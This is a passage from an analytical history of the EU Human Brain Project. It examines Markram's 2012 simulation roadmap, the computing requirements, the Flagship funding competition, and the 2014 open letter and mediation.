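### The roadmap of 2012

By May 2011 the date had moved to 2023. Markram was seeking European money for the Human Brain Project, which he estimated would need one to three billion euros. The French site RT Flash reported his promise that, if the European Union provided the funding, the project would deliver by 2023 an infrastructure capable of simulating the human brain and running simulated drug tests. This was a smaller promise than a finished simulation of the brain. The ten years also now started with the grant, which could not arrive before 2012 or 2013.

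Markram (2012) set out the stages in the June issue of *Scientific American*. The magazine printed them as a chart under the heading "More Computer = More Brain" and credited it to Mitchell Waldrop's February 2012 article in *Nature*. The neuron counts below were calculated by multiplying the chart's units.

| Year | Model | Neurons | Increase over the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | single neuron | 1 | – |
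| 2008 | one cortical column | 10,000 | 10,000 times in 3 years |
| 2011 | "mesocircuit" of 100 columns | 1 million | 100 times in 3 years |
| 2014 | complete rodent brain (100 mesocircuits) | 100 million | 100 times in 3 years |
| 2023 | complete human brain (1,000 rodent brains) | 100 billion | 1,000 times in 9 years |

The units are round numbers. In the text, Markram put a rat brain at 200 million neurons and a human brain at 89 billion, a ratio of about 450.

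The date for the rodent brain had also slipped, from 2010 in Lehrer's article to 2014. Markram had not quite given up the earlier date for the human brain. He wrote that scientists could be running the first simulations of it "by the end of this decade", when computers would be powerful enough. That is compatible with the 2023 date if the first simulations were to be rough ones that the project would complete by then, but he didn't say how a first simulation would differ from a complete one. The magazine's summary box was vaguer. According to the box, digital brains might by 2020 represent the inner workings of "a single brain cell or even the whole brain". The lower end of that range was close to what the chart listed for 2005.

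Markram's article improved on the talk in one respect, by describing some tests. Very young babies have some grasp of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 but not of higher ones, so a model of a newborn's brain would have to show both the ability and the limit. The "litmus test" would come when the team connected the virtual brain to a virtual body in a realistic virtual environment. Only then could researchers teach it skills and judge whether it was truly intelligent. These tests apply to readings 3 and 4, and the chart gives no date for either.

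### The computing arithmetic

Markram wrote that petaflop machines were enough to model a rat brain at the cellular level and that a human brain would need an exaflop machine, which he expected around 2020. The table below divides each computer's peak speed by the number of neurons it would have to simulate.

| Model | Computer's peak speed | Neurons | Operations a second per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
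| Column, 2008 | 22.8 trillion | 10,000 | 2.3 billion |
| Blue Brain, May 2011 | about 45 trillion (estimate) | 360,000 | about 120 million |
| Planned rat brain | 1 petaflop | 200 million | 5 million |
| Planned human brain | 1 exaflop | 89 billion | 11 million |

Each neuron in the planned human brain would get about 200 times less computing power than a neuron in the 2008 column. Most of this reduction would come between 2008 and 2014, when the roadmap required 10,000 times more neurons, while supercomputers growing by a factor of 1,000 a decade would become about 60 times more powerful. From the rodent to the human brain, the number of neurons and the available computing power would grow by nearly the same factor. Judged by computing alone, the rodent brain of 2014 was therefore the most ambitious target on the roadmap.

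The simplest way to close a 200-fold gap is to run the simulation slower than real time. The previous section estimated that a detailed neuron takes 1.6 billion operations for each simulated second, or about 2.8 billion with its synapses. An exaflop machine at peak speed would then need roughly 140 to 250 seconds to simulate one second of a human brain. That is acceptable for short experiments, since ten seconds of activity would take less than an hour, but far too slow for teaching a virtual brain skills, since one simulated day would take 140 to 250 days. Real programs run well below a machine's peak speed, so the actual times would be longer.

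Better software could also help, and the May 2011 report contains the one measurement of progress on this. Markram said that the first column had needed 10,000 processors for 10,000 neurons, and that his team could now reproduce some 360,000 neurons on 16,000 processors. This raised the number of neurons per processor from one to about 22. The estimate in the table assumes that the new processors were about as fast as the old ones. Markram did not say how fast the larger model ran. If each neuron still required 1.6 billion operations, the model ran at least 13 times slower than real time, and the gain came from fitting more neurons into the machine, not from reducing the computation per neuron. Even on the most favourable interpretation, simulating the human brain would have required a further improvement by a factor of about 11. The 360,000 neurons made up 36 columns, about a third of the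 mesocircuit due that year.

The remaining option is a simpler neuron. Eleven million operations a second is 11,000 per simulated millisecond, which by the counts in the first section is enough for roughly 10 to 50 compartments, with nothing left for synapses. Blue Brain used about 400. Some researchers think that a handful of compartments is often enough, so the loss might do no harm, but it went against Markram's own specification. According to a caption in his article, the simulation would have to capture "every detail" of neurons and glia, down to the exact shapes of the dendrites and axons. Cutting the branches back by a factor of ten or more would also have brought his model somewhat closer to the one he had called a hoax.

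IBM's later work suggests that even these figures make the plan look more feasible than it was. IBM's November 2012 simulation of 530 billion very simple neurons used 1.5 million processors and 1.5 petabytes of memory and still ran 1,500 times slower than a brain, according to The Scientist's *Building a Silicon Brain* (2019). Modha estimated that running it in real time would have taken 12 gigawatts. Based on operations per neuron, simulating that many point neurons in real time takes 2 to 20 petaflops, and the machine had a peak of about 20. Most of the shortfall presumably came from the synapses and the traffic between processors, which such counts leave out.

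### What the plan took for granted

The chart's heading reflects the central assumption, that limited computing held brain simulation back. Markram had told the TED audience that simulating the neocortex took only a handful of equations and a very big computer. He was right about the equations, but each contains constants that someone has to measure. In 2012 he wrote that a column holds a few hundred types of neuron, and the brain has more than 30 types of ion channel. If the amount of each of 30 channels were unknown in each of 200 cell types, the modeller would need 6,000 values, even if every channel were spread evenly over the cell. The same 200 types make 40,000 possible pairings, and each pairing can have its own probability of connecting and its own kind of synapse.

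A bigger computer does not supply any of these values. The chart nevertheless presents a rodent brain as a multiple of mesocircuits and a human brain as a multiple of rodent brains, although about four-fifths of a human's neurons are in the cerebellum, not the cortex.

Critics had objected that nobody could measure 100 trillion synapses. Markram agreed, but said the project could infer most of the wiring. His team would look for the rules by which genes produce cell types, cell types take up their positions, and cells connect. In theory, he wrote, these rules were all the information needed to start building a brain, since every fetus builds one from them. Software called the "brain builder" would apply the rules. The team would then compare the result with experiments, correct the rules where the two disagreed, and add more data where they agreed.

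He offered some evidence for this at TED, where he said that when his team swapped the neurons in the column for others of the same kinds, moved them or changed their number, the individual connections changed but the overall pattern of the circuit did not. If that holds in real brains, a modeller may not need to know which neuron connects to which. But the result came from simulated columns wired by the team's own software, so it showed that the method gave consistent answers without showing that they were correct.

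Seung criticized Blue Brain's method of turning a share of the touches between cells into synapses. The method followed what neuroscientists call Peters' Rule, which treats connections as random. Researchers had already found violations of the rule, and Seung suspected that they would find many more. He also suspected that the rule had survived only because nobody had a connectome of the cortex to check it against. If the wiring was wrong, the simulation would be wrong too. He acknowledged that Markram could add measured wiring once it existed.

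The comparison with a fetus has a further weakness, because a developing brain spends years removing and strengthening synapses in response to what the animal sees and does. Markram acknowledged that his first whole-brain simulations would skip this and start at an arbitrary age. A simulated adult brain would therefore need wiring shaped by experience, which rules about genes and cell types don't contain. The argument is stronger for a newborn's brain.

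The plan also assumed that much of the necessary data already existed and only needed collecting. Markram pointed to results scattered across laboratories around the world and to the millions of brain scans in hospital archives. He argued that because all mammals' brains follow common rules, the project could use a rodent brain as a template and add human detail step by step. Where data were missing, he hoped for shortcuts, such as predicting a neuron's shape and behaviour from the genes active in it, which was still a goal in 2012.

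Blue Brain's own experience counted against this optimism, since the team had already had to make new measurements of ion channels because published data were contradictory. Hospital scans can show which brain regions are damaged or linked, but not how two cells connect, because one point in an ordinary scan covers tens of thousands of neurons.

Markram ended the article by writing that funding would probably be the limiting factor for any group attempting such a simulation, and that the Human Brain Project was likely to cost at least as much as the Human Genome Project.

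## How the claim became a European flagship project, 2010–2013

In December 2009, five months after Markram's TED talk, European ministers backed a plan that could provide money on the scale he wanted. It proposed a few research programmes, called Flagships, each bringing together laboratories from many countries to pursue one goal. A Flagship could run for up to ten years and cost up to €100 million a year. The largest earlier European projects combining neuroscience and computing had received €12 million over four years, according to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014) by Frégnac and Laurent, two neuroscientists who joined the project and later criticised it.

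Markram had sat on the 27-member advisory group that endorsed the scheme, as Waldrop reported in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, a reprint of Nature's February 2012 feature "Brain in a box". Markram began organising an entry at once.

### The competition

The Flagships belonged to Future and Emerging Technologies (FET), the Commission's programme for high-risk research in information and communication technologies (ICT). In the brochure *Building FET Flagships* (2011), the Commission presented them as a way to make Europe more competitive, and Neelie Kroes, the commissioner in charge, complained that rival countries spent far more on ICT research. A brain project seeking Flagship funding therefore had to promise benefits for computing as well as neuroscience.

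The Commission opened the competition in July 2010 and received 23 proposals, according to the brochure (other counts range from 21 to 26). A panel of scientists, research managers and industrialists ranked them by scientific excellence, potential for breakthroughs, and likely impact on Europe's social and industrial problems. In May 2011 the Commission gave each of the top six about €1.5 million and a year to turn its idea into a full plan.

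- The Human Brain Project, led from EPFL.
- Guardian Angels, also from EPFL, which wanted to develop tiny sensors that detect and respond to danger in the environment.
- Graphene, on uses for a sheet of carbon one atom thick.
- FuturICT, whose plans included a "Living Earth Simulator" to model society and the economy.
- IT Future of Medicine, on better use of research data in health care.
- Robot Companions for Citizens, which proposed soft-bodied robots for lonely people.

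Compared with these, simulating a brain was not an unusually bold idea. Paolo Dario, who coordinated the robot project, told Physics Today (*Europe to invest billions in multinational science initiatives*, 2011) that the teams wanted to do something "more useful than going to the Moon". Scientific American's *Brain Project, Robot Companions among Finalists in Billion-Euro Technology Contest* attributed the shortlisting to "the grandeur of their vision". Two of the panel's three criteria rewarded the size of the possible result. The finalists also had to show that their plans were feasible, but the published criteria did not require a result by a fixed date.

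The HBP team delivered its report to the Commission in April 2012 and its final proposal on 23 October. *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* (Abbott, 2013) broke the news on 23 January 2013 that the HBP and Graphene had won European funding, and the Commission confirmed it five days later. Jari Kinaret, a physicist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, led the graphene project. His team's promise was easier to keep because physicists had been making graphene since 2004 and the remaining task was to find uses for it.

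Another expert panel, including Nobel laureates and industrialists, had chosen the winners from the six, according to ICFO's *Graphene Flagship* (2013). Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* nevertheless called the process a "political black box in Brussels" and contrasted it with the American BRAIN Initiative, in which many teams compete for grants through ordinary peer review.

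### How the wording changed

Unlike Markram's TED talk, the Human Brain Project proposal of October 2010 gave no date for simulating a human brain, but its ambitions were just as large. The team planned to model the brains of rats, mice, cats, monkeys and finally humans, on a computer at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest of the day. They would connect the models to robots and compare the models' memory, behaviour and intelligence with those of animals and people. They hoped to achieve "genuine intelligence for robots", which might work as domestic helpers, carers and butlers.

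In a more sober passage of the same proposal, the team wrote that it would be "a major breakthrough" if a biologically detailed model could support even very simple behaviour, such as finding a way around obstacles or remembering the location of a reward. This would be a small first step towards reading 3, a network that behaves like a brain, and no detailed model had yet achieved it.

Later statements of the goal moved further from the simulated brain. *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the Human Brain Project's closing brochure, includes the 2012 version. Human Brain Project (2013), a copy of the project's website, shows the version from the final proposal, which was on the site when the project won. Between these versions, in June 2012, Markram published his roadmap in the *Scientific American* article *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*. The Commission announced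 the award in *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013).

| Date | Where | Stated aim | Date for a simulated human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | Markram's TED talk | "We can do it within 10 years" | 2019 |
| October 2010 | First proposal | "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain" | none |
| April 2012 | Report to the Commission | "lay the technical foundations for a new model of ICT-based brain research" | none in the goal statement |
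| June 2012 | Markram's article | "a unified working model of the brain" | first simulations around 2020, complete by 2023 |
| October 2012 | Final proposal | "a completely new ICT infrastructure", and "ultimately to emulate" the brain's computational capabilities | "ultimately" |
| January 2013 | Commission's announcement | a facility for developing "the most detailed model of the brain" | none |

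Anyone could check the TED promise in July 2019. Failure to "pave the way" or "lay the technical foundations" is much harder to identify, because almost any useful software or database would help to do both. "Ultimately" sets no deadline. The Commission's phrase is slightly easier to test, since people can compare models, but the most detailed model in the world could still cover only a small part of a brain.

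By the time of the award, the only dated forecast of a simulated human brain was in Markram's magazine article, published two months after his team had described a more modest goal to the Commission. The project had a fixed length and budget, but its stated goals did not commit anyone to finishing a simulated brain by 2023.

The modest goal was probably the more honest one, because nobody knew how much detail a simulation needed or had the measurements to build it, while a team could certainly build databases, simulation software and computing facilities in ten years. But the public went on hearing the older promise. The day after the announcement, the European neuroscience federation FENS told its members in *Europe gives 2bn euros to science* (2013) that the project would try to build "a computer-based copy of a human brain".

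Both versions were still circulating when the project started in October 2013. AIwire's *EU Scientists Kick Off $1.6 Billion Human Brain Project* (2013) told readers to expect "a complete computer simulation of the brain", then quoted Markram describing the project as an attempt to build new computer technology for collecting what researchers already knew. Three months later, in the Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A* (2014), Daniel Pasini, the Commission officer responsible for the HBP, described it as "a data integration program" that would mainly use data from other projects.

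### The objections in Bern

Neuroscientists had their first real chance to question Markram about the proposal on 20 January 2012, at a meeting of the Swiss Academy of Sciences in Bern. The meeting was officially an overview of large-scale computer modelling. Waldrop reported that Markram had expected something like a lynching, and that one of his colleagues called the plan "crap".

Rodney Douglas, co-director of the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, made the broadest objection. Markram had discovered neuroscience as a student in Douglas's laboratory in Cape Town. Douglas conceded that visionaries are sometimes necessary, "but what if they're passionately wrong?" He argued that because researchers knew so little about the brain, they needed as many people as possible pursuing different ideas, and that putting so much scarce money into one project would reduce that variety.

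Markram replied that neuroscientists were publishing 60,000 papers a year, each about a small part of the brain, and had no plan for putting them together. He proposed to do so by building unified models. This was a good argument for integrating data, but it didn't address Douglas's point, since a field can integrate its data without one group deciding what kind of model to build. Markram responded that the finished facility would let anyone build models at any level of detail. Whether it would depended on who ran it, and many critics doubted that Markram would be open to ideas other than his own.

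Other modellers in Bern objected to Markram's method. Most of them used simple model neurons to study functions such as pattern recognition, and they thought a model with every ion channel might be no easier to understand than a real brain. Markram answered that once a modeller simplifies the biology, nobody can be sure that the model's behaviour has anything to do with how the brain works. He accepted that his approach needed many educated guesses, which his team would replace as experimental results appeared. The team was already updating the Blue Brain model every week.

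Kevan Martin, the other director of the Zurich institute, told Waldrop in an e-mail that he could not imagine how anyone would measure more than a handful of rodent brain regions in such detail within ten years. He thought the brains of flies, fish, birds and monkeys were even further out of reach. His forecast contradicted Markram's roadmap, which had a complete rodent brain in 2014.

Either man could cite Blue Brain's progress in his favor. By early 2012 the team had simulated 100 connected columns, a step due in 2011, so it was roughly on schedule. But all the columns came from the same small part of the rat's cortex. They showed that the team could enlarge its model, whereas Martin was asking about regions nobody had measured in this way. He also pointed out that the simulated tissue, still cut off from the senses and the rest of the brain, did almost nothing interesting.

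Many of the critics were also irritated that Markram made his case through the news media instead of papers and conferences. One researcher at the Zurich institute feared that the whole field would suffer in ten years, when the predictions had failed and politicians would say, "But you promised!" Markram denied that he had encouraged hype. He told one questioner that he had never said the project would replace animal experiments, only that simulation helps researchers choose the most useful ones. The 2010 proposal did not promise to replace them either, but it did promise "a drastic reduction in the use of animals in research", which probably helped the idea spread.

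The Zurich critics had an interest in the outcome. Switzerland, as host, would have to pay a substantial share of the HBP's costs, and they feared this would leave too little money for other neuroscience. Their institute and EPFL also shared a governing board, which had asked the Swiss parliament for 75 million Swiss francs for Blue Brain for 2013 to 2016, more than ten times the project's existing budget. However, the board made the request after a review by four experts, two of them outspoken sceptics of Markram's approach, so his support in Switzerland went beyond his own university.

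Frégnac and Laurent recalled that neuroscientists had made similar complaints in the project's early days, arguing that large simulations make little sense unless data constrain them and researchers use them to test precise hypotheses. There was no connectome to guide the simulations, no common format for combining data that laboratories had collected under different conditions and, most importantly in their view, no biological hypothesis to test.

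### Why so many laboratories joined

Despite all this, the consortium kept growing. By early 2012 it had about 150 principal investigators at 70 institutions in 22 countries, and when it won it had 87 institutions. *Introducing the Human Brain Project*, a short paper by Markram, Meier and colleagues from the candidate stage, lists well-known researchers among its authors, such as Stanislas Dehaene, who studies consciousness, and the theorist Haim Sompolinsky. The 2010 proposal even listed Terry Sejnowski, an early critic of Blue Brain, among dozens of scientists interested in taking part.

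Frégnac and Laurent explained that they and others disagreed with parts of the proposal and with some of the promises used to sell it. They signed up anyway because such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again and they trusted that the scientific details would take shape gradually through open collaboration. Many scientists also feared that a large brain project would draw money away from basic research. This gave them a reason to oppose the project but also a reason to join, because a laboratory that stayed outside could lose existing funding without receiving any from the project.

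The goal was vague enough for people with different aims to support it. A clinician could join for the data on brain diseases and an engineer for the brain-inspired chips, without believing that anyone would simulate a human brain by 2023. In a one-page summary, the Human Brain Project advertised funding for groups outside the original consortium to work "on themes of their own choosing". Markram had good reason to welcome them all, since, according to Frégnac and Laurent, the selection criteria included the size of the scientific community behind a proposal. A long list of members was therefore weak evidence that neuroscientists believed in the ten-year claim.

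### What the billion euros consisted of

The Commission announced that the two winners were "set to receive one billion euros each". Two days later, *Two biggest research projects in EU history get €2B go-ahead* (Science|Business, 2013) reported that this money was guaranteed, whatever happened to the rest of the EU's research budget. But the Commission expected to pay only about half that amount.

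EPFL put the project's total cost at €1.19 billion in *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding*. In the April 2012 report, the team had asked the European Commission for only €643 million, or 54% of that. The rest was to come from other sources, such as national governments, universities and industry.

This arrangement led to a division between a core project, which the Commission would pay for, and partnering projects, which had to bring their own money. FLAG-ERA (2017), a network of national and regional research funders that the Flagships relied on, described the split as half and half. A scientist who wanted to run a partnering project first had to win a grant from a funding agency at home or from a private source. The HBP's managers would then decide whether to accept the project. They had not yet settled how they would choose, but Frégnac and Laurent presumed that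 applicants would have to promise to hand over data.

Frégnac and Laurent put the core project's share at about €430 million and called the partnering half "entirely hypothetical". If the ramp-up money described below came on top of the €430 million, the Commission's contribution would be about €484 million, three-quarters of what the team had requested. The Commission officially said only that each Flagship could expect around €50 million a year, depending on the available budget, the quality of its proposals and its performance.

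The arrangement also made a promise with a deadline harder to keep. Markram had estimated in 2011 that the project would need one to three billion euros, and it reached one billion only by counting money that nobody had yet awarded. National agencies would decide which partnering projects to fund, and they didn't have to fund the measurements that a brain simulation needed most.

The first stage, called the ramp-up phase, began on 1 October 2013 and was to last 30 months, with about €55 million from the Commission. Split equally among the 87 institutions in the winning proposal, that would have been about €250,000 a year each, enough for a handful of researchers. Most of the money would come in the second stage. To get it, the directors had to submit a new plan in 2014, and they chose to leave out the project's cognitive neuroscience programme.

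## The 2014 open letter and the change of leadership

In January 2014, three months after the project began, the directors started writing a plan for a Framework Partnership Agreement, a contract between the Commission and a Flagship's institutions. Such a contract has no budget of its own, but it sets the research programme that later grants fund, so a subject left out at this stage would be hard to bring back. Stanislas Dehaene, who led the cognitive neuroscience subproject, told Nature for its report *Row hits flagship brain plan* that he saw "no need to rewrite the project only months after it came into existence".

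According to Frégnac and Laurent, the plan changed during the spring to end research on non-human primates and limit the remaining experiments mostly to human brain imaging and atlases. An atlas records where genes are active, which types of cell a region contains and how they connect, but not what the region does. At the end of May the executive committee cut cognitive neuroscience from the core project. The committee's three members were Markram, the neurologist Richard Frackowiak and Karlheinz Meier, a physicist at Heidelberg University. Dehaene withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. All 18 of the subproject's principal investigators, including him, resigned.

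This cut affected the simulation as well as the laboratories, because checking whether a simulated brain behaved like a real one (reading 3) would require results like those from Dehaene's subproject. The subproject studied how people make decisions and control their emotions, and its first-year results included an experiment on how sure people are of their own choices. Some of the cognitive work was to continue as partnering projects, according to Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014), but these had no guaranteed funding.

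### The letter of 7 July

On Monday 7 July, just over 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission their *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud centre in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva coordinated it. The signatories called the project's general aim noble but wrote that the HBP was "not on course". Many laboratories had refused to join at the start because they found the approach too narrow, others had since left, and now the directors had removed a whole neuroscience subproject. The signatories expected a proper review to find "substantial failures", especially in governance, flexibility and openness.

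The signatories of the open letter wanted the Commission to change the review that was about to decide on the second phase. They asked for reviewers who were independent scientists with a range of approaches to neuroscience, and they wanted the Commission to publish the reviewers' names. Some of the reviewers would then join the project's external steering committee to make sure that the directors carried out the recommendations. If the review could not meet these conditions, the signatories wanted the Commission and the member states to move the HBP's money into ordinary grants for individual neuroscientists, for example through the European Research Council.

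The signatories ended the letter by threatening not to apply for partnering projects, and to urge their colleagues not to apply either, if the Commission did not adopt the recommendations. In the letter's summary, which Time.Graphics' *Critical Letter of HBP Scientists* (2020) reproduces, they said they were particularly worried that these projects would tie up much of the national money for neuroscience. The threat was serious because the partnering half of the budget depended on scientists like them. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could leave the HBP's planned databases empty.

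The first signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a share of the Nobel Prize in medicine three months later, and Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin, the Zurich critics from the Bern meeting. Haim Sompolinsky, who co-wrote the project's introductory paper, also signed, but Dehaene did not. By Thursday the letter had 517 signatures, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), and by early September it had more than 750.

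### How the project and the Commission answered

Markram's first reaction was bitter. He told Scientific American for its blog post *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that scientists who believed rumours and "just want money for their next experiment" were tearing the project apart. He thought neuroscience would take decades more to mature to the level of other disciplines.

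The project's official reply, printed in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, was more conciliatory. The HBP's members were "saddened" by the letter but recognised that its signatories had important concerns, and they invited them to a direct scientific exchange. Within days Markram conceded that there were "some valid concerns" and "some excellent scientists in the letter", and that the project's goals were not clear to everyone. HBP officials met some of the signatories on 10 July, as Grant reported in *Human Brain Project Addresses Detractors*.

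Markram was right that many signatories stood to gain if the Commission moved the money into grants, but he also had an interest in keeping it where it was. Neither interest tells us whether the criticisms were correct. He also argued that the HBP had to work for Europe's 10,000 neuroscientists and not just for 400 of them. Even 750 signatures would be under 8% of that number, though nobody had asked the other 9,000 or so for their views.

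The Commission replied on 18 July in a blog post by Robert Madelin, the director general responsible for its digital agenda. He wrote that he took the letter seriously and was "pretty confident" that the next few months would bring a satisfactory approach. Independent experts were already evaluating the partnership agreement and would report in September on the project's governance and the balance between its core and partnering parts. According to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Madelin responds to Human Brain Project criticism* (2014), he expected their evaluation to settle how to integrate the cognitive neuroscientists. But he would not intervene in the science, writing that "the exact scope of the project is a matter for the project itself," as quoted in Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014).

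That position was awkward, because the signatories were complaining about the same three men who decided the project's scope. Some of the signatories issued a response on 21 July, which Anthony Picciano posted with his blog article *Neuroscience*. They welcomed the suggestion that the Commission would hold back the budget until it had a satisfactory answer, but wanted to know who would judge the answer.

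### The objection to the way the project was run

Frégnac and Laurent asked in September why the Commission had given nearly all the power over a huge public project to one academic institution and three scientists, two of whom worked there. They pointed out that even grants of a few tens of thousands of euros come with strict oversight, and that organisations with experienced managers, such as CERN or the European Space Agency, usually handle projects as large as the HBP. They were concerned that not all the partners had read or been able to see the 180-page draft of the new agreement. Few partners seemed to know about a planned private foundation, run from Switzerland, that would exploit the project's commercial results.

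Markram called the accusations of poor transparency "entirely groundless" and said they represented a minority view within the project. Meier agreed that the HBP was as open as other very large projects and suggested that biologists were less used to working on that scale than physicists. Meier's defence is weak, because the Graphene Flagship was also large and led by a physicist, yet it had put the leaders of all its subprojects on its executive board and had caused little controversy.

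Some critics also accused the directors of favouritism in awarding grants. Markram replied that the Commission had run the open calls for new partners, that reviewers had judged the 400 proposals purely on merit, and that many applicants were disappointed because only 5% had succeeded. His reply covers the roughly 20 winners of those calls, but not the much larger share of the money that went to institutions already in the consortium.

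He had agreed to some reforms before the letter went out. The project's advisory boards had recommended that the leaders of the 13 subprojects elect the executive committee for terms of at most three years, and that the committee's chair should not lead a subproject. Mainen thought this missed the main failing, that the HBP represented only its executive when it should represent all its members and neuroscience at large.

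The American BRAIN Initiative had met similar distrust a year earlier and handled it differently. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, the National Institute of Mental Health put the initiative on hold, named a panel of 15 leading brain researchers, and spent a year defining the programme in public workshops. Markram told Science|Business that every big science project had faced a rebellion. He may be right, but the American case suggests that opening up the planning can calm such a rebellion.

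### The objection that the project had become too narrow

Mainen thought the HBP had become a computing project with no realistic plan for understanding brain function, contrary to how Markram and his colleagues had promoted it. Frégnac and Laurent also accused the organisers of bad faith, saying they had recruited well-funded neuroscience laboratories for their credibility and ultimately their data, and were now gradually pushing them out.

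The HBP replied officially that it was "not a funding mechanism" and could not include all worthy work at every stage. It said it would serve neuroscientists by building technology they could all use. That fairly describes a shared facility, and it fits the modest goal the consortium had given the Commission in April 2012. But the project had competed with "brain" in its name, and its official descriptions promised insights into "what it means to be human", so the neuroscientists had reason to feel misled.

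The narrowing also weakened the HBP by its own standards. With only databases, software and supercomputers, the project could check that a simulated region had the right numbers of cells and plausible electrical rhythms, but it would have no laboratories of its own to test whether the simulation could do anything a brain does. Frégnac and Laurent wrote that a huge database feeding simulations, with no experiments to correct them, was "at best, a waste of time and money".

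They saw three possible solutions. The HBP could drop neuroscience and change its name. The Commission could split it into a technology project and an independent fund for neuroscience. Or the directors could bring back the experimental work, with substantial funding and on conditions that neuroscientists would accept. They thought this last option would be the most challenging.

### The objection to the simulation itself

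The letter barely touches on whether anyone could simulate a human brain, but several signatories did discuss the question. Laurent, who had signed, and Frégnac, who had not, repeated the early complaints that researchers had no connectome to constrain the model and no hypothesis to test with it.

The lack of a connectome is the stronger complaint, since in 2014 the HBP had neither measurements of the wiring in most of the brain nor reliable rules for predicting it. According to *Brain in the Shell*, Haueis and Slaby's philosophical analysis of the HBP, the project's planners still assumed that most of the necessary data existed, while most researchers thought the data were largely missing.

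The planners also argued that scientists could manipulate a simulated brain in ways that are difficult or impossible in living tissue. Haueis and Slaby pointed out that this argument presents the lack of comparison with experiments as a strength. Simulation does have this advantage if the model is accurate. But if the model has the wrong ion channels, a simulated drug trial will give precise results that don't apply to a real brain, and only a laboratory experiment can reveal the mistake.

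The complaint about hypotheses is easier to answer. Scientists often build useful things, such as star catalogues and genome sequences, without a particular hypothesis in mind, and a working model of the brain could be a similar resource. Frégnac and Laurent needed to show that a simulation is harder to check than a catalogue, and their point about missing corrective experiments partly shows this.

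Peter Dayan, who directed a computational neuroscience unit at University College London, had a more basic objection. He told the Guardian that the project's apparent main goal, building the capacity for a larger simulation of the human brain, was "radically premature", as quoted in The Long and Short's *The billion piece puzzle*. He also thought it was "crazy" to believe that researchers knew enough about the brain to know what to simulate, according to Grant, in *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project*. Dayan didn't oppose computer modelling, which was his own field, and he supported the HBP's plans for shared data and software. His doubt was about which details to simulate, a question that Zanichelli and colleagues still called unresolved in 2025.

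Markram told the BBC that the opposition was "premature" and that the signatories were reluctant to accept a new way of doing neuroscience. That doesn't address Dayan's point, because a new method still needs some way of deciding what to include. Markram's answer was to include as much biology as possible, which was the assumption in dispute.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought that neither the HBP nor the BRAIN Initiative had confronted the question of what a good theory of the brain would look like. In a New York Times article that Picciano excerpted, he called for a bridge between the languages of neuroscience and psychology, and wrote that such bridges appear perhaps once in a generation.

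### CERN, the genome and Einstein

The project's defenders often compared it with earlier successes. Frackowiak called the HBP "a CERN for the brain" in New Scientist on 16 July, and Markram was still using the phrase the following March. Frégnac and Laurent answered that CERN is a cooperative organisation built around large shared instruments, which physicists use to collect data and test carefully constructed hypotheses. The HBP's plan relied mostly on existing data.

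Supporters also pointed out that the Human Genome Project had proved wrong the many biologists who attacked it. Markram said that its critics had feared for the funding of other experiments, while molecular biologists were now "the best funded scientists in the world". That is a good reply to the fear of losing grants, though it shows only that the fear was mistaken once. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological problems. It aimed to sequence human DNA, so everyone could tell how much of the job was done. The HBP had no agreed test for whether a brain simulation was finished.

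Markram's third comparison was with Einstein. He recalled that some hundred people had signed a letter against the general theory of relativity. But his comparisons left out the ideas that did not survive their critics. Einstein's theory had also made precise predictions that astronomers could check, and Blue Brain had not yet done anything comparable.

### What the signatories predicted

The signatories warned that the HBP's narrow focus created "a significant risk" that the project would fail to meet its goals, and gave this as a reason why laboratories had stayed out. This was the closest they came to a forecast. They gave no probability and no date by which a simulation would or would not exist, so the letter should not be counted as several hundred forecasts that the ten-year promise would fail. Somebody who believed that a simulated human brain was possible by 2023 could have signed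 in good conscience, out of anger at the management or concern for cognitive neuroscience.

A few of them went further under their own names:

- Kevan Martin had already made the most specific forecast in 2012, when he doubted that anyone could measure more than a handful of rodent brain regions in ten years.
- James Bednar, who ran a doctoral programme in neuroinformatics at the University of Edinburgh, said in March 2015 that he hoped the HBP would not fail but "would not put any of my own money" on its success. He was a strong supporter of computational methods. He didn't define success or give odds.
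- Dayan's "radically premature" implies that ten years was too short, but he didn't say how long would be enough.

Science|Business also reported in July 2014 that opponents thought the results were "many decades and experiments away from reality". It didn't attribute this estimate to anyone in particular, but it then quoted Ray Dolan of University College London, a signatory, on the project's "PR fluff". "None of us believe that what he's promised can be done," Eilon Vaadia told Scientific American in 2015. Vaadia, who directed a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, isn't among the first signatories.

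Most of the sceptics expressed strong opinions without giving numbers. Apart from Martin's, their statements are hard to score, like the HBP's official goals.

### The mediation

The Commission's experts reported in September 2014 and agreed with part of the letter. They wanted the HBP to integrate cognitive neuroscience as in the original proposal, revise its governance, and improve its transparency and communication. That month Philippe Gillet of EPFL became president of the HBP's board of directors, according to slides that the Human Brain Project (2015) prepared for its funders.

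The project then turned to a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who chaired the Jülich research centre in Germany. Accounts differ on who appointed him. According to the HBP's slides, it was the board of directors, which decided on mediation in October, but Pouget thanked the Commission for it in Swissinfo's *Europe’s brain project is ‘back on track’*. Gènéthique had already reported the appointment on 17 September, so the board may have been confirming an earlier choice. Scientific American later reported that Markram started the mediation in March 2015, but that is when it ended.

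Marquardt's task was to examine the governance and find a new scientific balance. He led two working groups with members from inside and outside the project, 30 experts according to Seed Daily and 27 according to Scientific American. Not all the members were neutral, since Dayan had signed the letter and Marquardt's own centre housed one of the HBP's four supercomputers. But both sides were represented, which makes it significant that all but two members agreed on a 53-page report that supported the critics on almost every point.

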